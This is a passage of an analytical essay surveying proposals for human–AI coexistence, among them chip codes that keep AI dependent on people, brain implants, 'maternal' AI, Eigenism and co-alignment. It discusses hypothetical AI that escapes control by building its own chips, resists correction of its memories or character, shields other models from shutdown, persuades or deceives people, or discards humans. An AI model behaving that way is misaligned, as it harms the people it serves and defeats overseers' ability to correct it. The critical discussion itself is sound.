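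This is a good reason to settle the law early, since habits and institutions take time to develop. But it mainly explains why humans would respect AI's rights. Once AI had become stronger than humans, it would need its own reason to respect their rights, such as profitable trade or concern for people. Sekatskaya expects other AIs to enforce the law, because they could match a lawbreaker's speed and intelligence. Those AIs would protect people only if they wanted to, or if they expected to be the lawbreaker's next victims.

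### The current legal position

No US court would currently treat an AI as the owner of money or as a party to a contract. Software can already make a contract without a human reviewing it, but the contract binds the person or company using the software. Corporations aren't human but have legal rights, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal is less strange than it sounds. But a corporation acts through people, whom a court can fine or imprison.

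Several US states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to AI, animals and natural features such as rivers. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the EU never created that status.

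The state laws address Bengio's worry for now, since an owner in Idaho can switch off an AI without violating any legal right of the AI's. They also rule out the kind of bargain that Salib and Goldstein want. An Idaho company could promise an AI computing time in return for a vaccine, but the AI couldn't sue if the company broke the promise.

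## Proposals for a lasting symbiosis

Courts can't make an AI keep a contract once it is stronger than the state, and by then it may not want anything people could sell it. Several researchers have therefore looked for a bond between people and AI that could outlast trade. Their proposals include keeping AI dependent on people, joining human brains to machines, and building AI that cares for people as a parent does or regards them as part of itself.

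### Coral and its algae

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers coral and its algae as a rough model of what humans and AI should aim for. Reef-building corals are animals that house single-celled algae inside their cells. The algae use sunlight to make sugar and pass much of it to the coral, which gives them shelter and nutrients. Hendrycks says the algae don't compete for dominance, because the two sides depend on each other. In a similar partnership between humans and AI, people would contribute lived experience, and AI would contribute memory and speed.

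But a few weeks of unusually warm water can end the partnership. The coral loses its algae, turns white and may starve. Some corals recover by taking in new algae, sometimes of a kind that copes better with heat. About half of all stony coral species have no algae and live on the food they catch. Neither partner cares about the other, so nothing holds them together once the arrangement stops being useful. A proposal for humans and AI therefore has to explain what would happen if AI found a better source of whatever people had been giving it.

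### Mutualism under governance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, accepts that partnerships in nature are conditional, and asks which conditions would keep a human–AI partnership stable. Mutual need would hold it together, since people want help with memory, prediction and physical work, and AI needs data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate. To keep either side from exploiting the other, institutions would audit AI systems, release them in stages and keep the ability to undo a release. Chakraborty calls this "conditional mutualism under governance".

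In the mathematical model, each person and each AI has a level of physical security, psychological trust and social legitimacy. Each AI also has a level of freedom to develop. All these levels change in whatever direction most increases

*J* = *αS* + *βU* + *γR* + *δD* − *λC*,

where *S* is safety, *U* is the benefit that humans and AI give each other, *R* is how easily people can reverse changes, *D* is AI's freedom to develop, and *C* is conflict. The Greek letters are weights.

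Mutual benefit reinforces itself, since thriving AI helps people thrive and they can then do more for AI. Without enough braking, the process could run away. If we leave out the weights, Chakraborty proves that the model settles into the same state wherever it starts, provided that

*μ*<sub>min</sub>(*Q* + *G* + *K*) > *μ*<sub>max</sub>(*M*).

*Q* stands for natural limits on growth, *G* for governance, *K* for penalties on conflict and *M* for mutual benefit. Each is a matrix, and *μ*<sub>min</sub> and *μ*<sub>max</sub> are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The condition requires the weakest braking to exceed the strongest self-reinforcement.

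A simplified version has one human and one AI. Suppose each gets 1 unit of outside support, loses 2 units for every unit of its own level, and gains 1 unit for every unit of the other's level. Both settle at a level of 1. If stricter governance raises this loss from 2 units to 5, both settle at 0.25. Governance makes stability easier to achieve, but it can also leave both sides worse off.

Chakraborty also ran a smaller simulation, starting from 1,225 combinations of AI development and governance levels. It ended in coexistence in 52.5% of cases, domination by AI in 40.5%, and a partnership with little benefit in 7.0%. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and high levels tended to lead to domination. In a separate comparison, an index of coexistence reached 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none, and 0.352 with too much.

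These percentages depend on equations and starting ranges that Chakraborty chose for illustration, so they are not probabilities. The simulation also can't satisfy the theorem's condition, because if it did, every starting point would lead to the same state.

The model also leaves out the case that matters most here, in which an AI benefits a person but gets nothing in return. It scores how well a person and an AI suit each other by averaging two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how well the AI supplies what the person wants and one for the reverse. If the AI supplies everything and the person supplies nothing, the average is 0.5. The equations apply that 0.5 in both directions, so the AI still benefits from someone who gives it nothing. Mohseni's model does allow AI to become fully independent, in which case the mutual benefit ends unless the AI cares about people.

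### Making AI unable to multiply without people

Developers might try to stop AI from ever becoming independent. Hendrycks, whose earlier work described how natural selection might favour selfish AI, has considered making AI's ability to propagate depend on humans. For example, advanced chips might run only with a code that people had to renew every month. An AI that killed everyone would then stop running when its codes expired, and people could refuse to renew the codes of an AI that mistreated them.

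Hendrycks doubts that such dependence would last, because selection would favour AIs that needed people less. Suppose a million AI systems wait for human approval before copying themselves, and so double in number every 12 months. One system finds a way round the rule and doubles every 6 months. Its copies would be as numerous as the others after about 20 years. If the doubling times were two weeks and one week, this would take about 40 weeks.

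Monitoring could slow this down. A good code is extremely hard to forge, but an AI wouldn't need one if it could build chips that worked without it. It would have a strong motive to build them, since the codes would limit almost anything it wanted to achieve. Even while it depended on the codes, an AI would need only the people who issued them and those who supported these people.

No one has tested such a system on an AI capable of building its own chips. The coral example is only limited encouragement, because coral restrains its algae partly by keeping nitrogen scarce, and algae can't study the coral and redesign themselves to need less.

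### Merging people with machines

If people became part of the AI, there might be no separate humans for it to discard. Elon Musk has described symbiosis with AI as one purpose of Neuralink, the brain-implant company he co-founded in 2016. A brain implant physically connects the person to the computer, whereas Licklider's symbiosis kept them separate.

Implants already help people with severe paralysis. In 2023, two research groups reported devices that let people who could no longer speak clearly produce 60 to 80 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. These devices decode what someone is trying to say. They don't let the person take part in a machine's reasoning, and nobody has shown that an implant could let a person match a superintelligence.

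Even a close connection between humans and AI might leave the human part with little to do. Suppose a brain and its artificial extension do equal amounts of computing at first, and the extension's computing then doubles every year. After 20 years, the brain would do about a millionth of the total. If the brain also slowed the extension down, the combined system might do better without it. The cells that absorbed the ancestors of mitochondria kept them for a very long time but took over most of their genes.

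A supporter of merging could answer that the brain would provide the goals and the machine only the means. A small part of a system can direct the rest, as a driver steers a truck. This answer assumes that the machine has no conflicting goals, or reliably defers to the brain when it does. If developers could ensure that, they would already have solved much of the problem merging was meant to solve.

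Merging would also leave out people who couldn't afford or didn't want it. They would depend on the enhanced people's goodwill, much as they might otherwise have on an AI's. Hendrycks gives brain implants and uploading a smaller role, as ways to preserve people when ordinary medicine fails, and wants living people protected in their present form.

### AI as a mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI to care about people for their own sake. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep a much more intelligent AI submissive. The only case he could think of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. So he wanted researchers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, though he didn't know how.

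Hinton expected most superintelligent mothers to keep the instinct, because they wouldn't want their children to die. Bostrom worries that agents will tend to protect their goals from change. If they do, the same tendency would help keep people safe, because an AI that truly cared about them would try to go on caring. In the inequality, *v* would be high, so the AI, unlike coral or its algae, would have a reason to keep its partner after *b* had fallen to almost nothing.

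Human mothers are good evidence that a powerful being can care for a weak one, but not that training can produce such care in a machine. Evolution favoured mothers who looked after their children because those children carried their genes. Even so, some mothers neglect their children, and few care as much about other people's children. An AI and every successor it built would have to care about eight billion people who are not their offspring.

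Yann LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own proposal, in which developers build fixed objectives into AI, including empathy and submission to humans. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, rejected the comparison with mothers and called for AI that protects human dignity and agency. A baby's crying works because its mother wants to help, but the baby can't veto a medical treatment or choose where the family lives. Most children eventually take charge of their own lives, but people under the care of a superintelligence might never.

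Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, reverse the roles and make people the parents. They propose that developers start with strong guidance, then gradually give AI more authority as it proves cooperative. Developers would include the AI's preferences in its training, negotiate its rules with it, and discuss updates with it instead of simply announcing a shutdown, as they might today. The goal is for the AI to adopt good values as its own, as a well-raised child might.

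They describe the hoped-for result as a Berge equilibrium, in which each side chooses what is best for the other. The theorem-proving system would run the data centre for the technicians' benefit, and the technicians would run it to prove theorems. This requires each side to know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to help, and be able to detect and penalize betrayal. Mossakowski and Grass say that current AI development meets none of these three conditions, and that people couldn't enforce any equilibrium once AI surpassed them.

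They predict that AI raised this way would deceive people less and handle unfamiliar moral problems better, and researchers could test this prediction. Their early practical evidence includes emails with Cade, an AI agent based on Claude, whose agreement with their approach would be weak support for it. They also hope that people could keep an AI interested by being creative and surprising. That might give an AI a reason to keep some people around, but the AI could lose interest, or a small population might be enough to hold it.

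### Changing human and AI values together

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, think that neither outside control nor an AI's own good character would be enough alone. Outside control would include automated tests that look for differences between an AI's values and human ones, explain their causes and help correct them. People would make the final decisions and set limits that AI must not cross, such as rules protecting human safety.

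For the AI's character, they propose a course of development modelled on how morality may have emerged in mammals:

1. The AI develops a sense of self, including an awareness of its body, its experiences and the effects of its actions.
2. It learns to distinguish itself from others and to work out what they believe and want.
3. It uses its own experience to imagine what others feel, and comes to care about their interests as it does about its own.
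4. Moral intuitions and then moral reasoning grow out of this empathy.

Zeng and colleagues want this training to begin while people can still control AI, so that empathy is already in place when control weakens. They cite two studies by members of their group in which agents with mechanisms for empathy put others' interests first in dilemmas. These early demonstrations don't show that the agents' concern for others would survive great increases in capability. Zeng and colleagues also warn that a system that understands people's beliefs can use that understanding to deceive them.

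Empathy based on the AI's own experience has the same weakness as Kornai and colleagues' proposal, since it might lead an AI with backups to underestimate what death means to people.

More unusually, Zeng and colleagues propose that human values should change too. They doubt that a superintelligence would keep conventional human values, and expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Under their proposed principles, people should show AI empathy, respect its privacy and take responsibility for what they create. AI should be altruistic, keep people safe and accept constraints. Both should respect each other's autonomy, cooperate and build trust. They want later generations of humans and AI to revise these principles together.

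This could help people give up prejudices, but it doesn't settle how far each side should move. Suppose people think AI should have none of the world's land, while AI thinks it should have all of it. Each year, people move towards AI's view by 10% of the remaining gap, and AI moves towards theirs by 1%. They eventually agree that AI should have

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

of the land. Both sides have adapted, and their values match perfectly, but people have given up nearly everything they originally wanted. A superintelligence that was better at persuasion could produce this result without any threat. To judge whether co-alignment had gone well, people would need some values that they didn't put up for negotiation, and the limits protecting human safety might provide a few.

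Shared values, like maternal care, could sustain the relationship between humans and AI after AI stopped needing people. But Zeng and colleagues accept that harmony isn't guaranteed, and that failure by either humans or AI would mean failure for both.

### AI that regards people as part of itself

Hendrycks would bind AI to people through its idea of itself. He argues that identity comes in degrees. A copy of an AI with the same memories is almost entirely the same AI, a distant descendant is only partly so, and a person who shares a long private history with an AI carries a little of its identity too. An agent that accepts Eigenism tries to maximise

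*S*<sub>u</sub> = Σ *c*<sub>u</sub>(*i*) · *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is the well-being of each being *i*, and *c*<sub>u</sub>(*i*) is how much of the agent's identity *u* that being carries. An egoist gives itself a *c* of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian gives everyone 1.

To calculate *c*, Hendrycks treats an identity as a collection of pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece equally among all who hold it. Suppose an AI's identity contains 100 units of information. It shares 60 with a million other systems, holds 30 alone, and shares 10 only with a technician it has solved problems with for years. The technician gets half the credit for those 10 units, so his *c* is 0.05. The AI's *c* is about 0.35.

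The technician's share depends on privacy. If the developer copied the shared history into a million other systems, his *c* would fall almost to zero. Hendrycks therefore considers personalisation and privacy safety measures, and thinks it is dangerous to build one generic model that serves hundreds of millions of people without close ties to any of them. He also wants to limit AIs' autonomy until they have formed such ties.

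But the same arithmetic can give the AI a reason to want the technician gone. If the AI's well-being is 10 and his is 6, together they contribute

0.35 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 3.8.

If he dies, the AI becomes the only holder of their shared history. Its *c* rises to 0.40, and the total rises to 4.0. The AI gains because the credit has moved from a less happy being to a happier one. If he alone held some of the AI's history, that part would be lost when he died, but the AI could record what he knew beforehand.

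Hendrycks accepts that there may be better ways to measure connection. One variant in his appendix gives extra protection to anyone whose part of the pattern nobody could reconstruct, which could make killing the technician unacceptable whatever the benefit. That would solve the problem in the example, but the protection would then come mainly from the rule against losing irreplaceable people, and developers would have to get an AI to adopt that rule.

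The paper reports no experiments of its own. Hendrycks predicts that very capable AIs will come to care about connected well-being, and cites research in which models had coherent preferences and protected other models from shutdown. The second finding is a mixed sign for humans. In 2023, he argued that AIs would tend to favour one another because preserving people wouldn't help AIs pass on their own information. What he now calls identity engineering is meant to change this by putting some of that information in people. No one yet knows whether an AI would value a person for that reason.

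### Whether other AIs would object

If many AIs had close ties to particular people, an attack on humanity would harm something each of them valued. Hendrycks expects these AIs to unite in defence of their human partners, which could protect people long after AI stopped needing their work. The bonded AIs would have to be strong enough to defeat the attackers. Their defence might also do little for people who had no AI companion, or whose companion was an old model that newer systems could easily overpower.

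He adds that an AI that discarded people would damage its reputation. Other AIs would see that it kept its commitments only while it lacked the power to break them, and might refuse to work with it. Even the best AI will also become outdated, and might then benefit from having helped establish a rule against discarding weaker partners.

How much an AI would lose depends on what other AIs do. Suppose 30% of AIs would betray any partner, human or AI, and the other 70% are loyal to fellow AIs. If only 10% of the loyal ones would discard humans, then an AI that does so has an

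0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81%

chance of being a traitor, and others have good reason to avoid it. But if 90% of the loyal ones would discard humans, the chance is only 32%, barely more than before. Reputation could therefore help to preserve a custom of treating people well, but it would do little to start one. Farmers who sold their horses for slaughter didn't usually lose the trust of their banks, because respectable farmers did the same. Hendrycks himself says that concern for reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent.

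For the longer term, he proposes a "continuation commons", a shared store of records and computing power that could sustain or restore both people and outdated AIs. Later generations would give less help, or none, to those who had harmed others. This would give an AI a reason to behave well if it expected to need help from its successors. That reason would be much weaker for an AI that could control its successors or prevent anyone from building them.

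### Living well at an AI's discretion

Sparrow argues that people would still be unfree even if one of these proposals worked and a superintelligence looked after them kindly for as long as they existed. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another if it *can* interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it does. A slave whose kind owner lets him go wherever he likes is still dominated, because the owner could withdraw that permission at any time.

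Under Pettit's proposed "eyeball test", people are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence because they would try to please it in case it turned against them, as dogs and cats learn to please whoever feeds them.

Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then carries out their decision. It would be more like a civil servant than a ruler. But he argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can stop it when they reject its reasons and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could do neither to a superintelligence that chose to ignore them. An AI that could never want to act against people might avoid the objection. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, or that it would count as a real agent, and he worries that its fixed idea of human interests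 might be wrong. He concludes that people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

Showing that a good life under an AI's power is better than extinction wouldn't answer Sparrow's point about freedom, and he allows that people might have reason to accept such a life in some circumstances. A better reply is that freedom doesn't require equal strength. No citizen can defeat an army alone, yet citizens can be free where courts, elections and soldiers who refuse unlawful orders prevent a government from doing as it likes. People might similarly divide power among many AIs, so that if one acted against humans the others would stop it, and keep control of something that all the AIs needed. People could then be much less intelligent than AI without being at its mercy.

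This reply succeeds only if the checks would work against AIs that wanted to remove them. If people's safety depended on all the AIs staying kind, Sparrow could say that people had many masters instead of one.

The proposals differ a good deal in how much control they leave people. Hinton's AI mother would listen to people because she cared, but they couldn't overrule her. Mossakowski and Grass would have people give up control deliberately, although people could slow the process in its early stages if an AI behaved badly. Someone could refuse a brain implant, but refusing wouldn't let them correct people who had accepted one.

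An AI that followed Eigenism would probably let people shut down spare copies, since its identity would survive in the others. But Hendrycks expects it to resist changes that erased its memories or altered its character. Its bond with people would consist largely of those memories, so a stronger bond might make it harder to correct an AI whose character had turned out badly.

Zeng and colleagues give people the final decision, and Chakraborty includes reversibility among the things a good relationship must preserve. Both proposals let people refuse and correct AI for as long as human institutions can enforce those decisions. Chips that stop working without regular human permission would give people the most direct veto, because they could refuse by doing nothing. People would lose that veto if AI learned to make its own chips.
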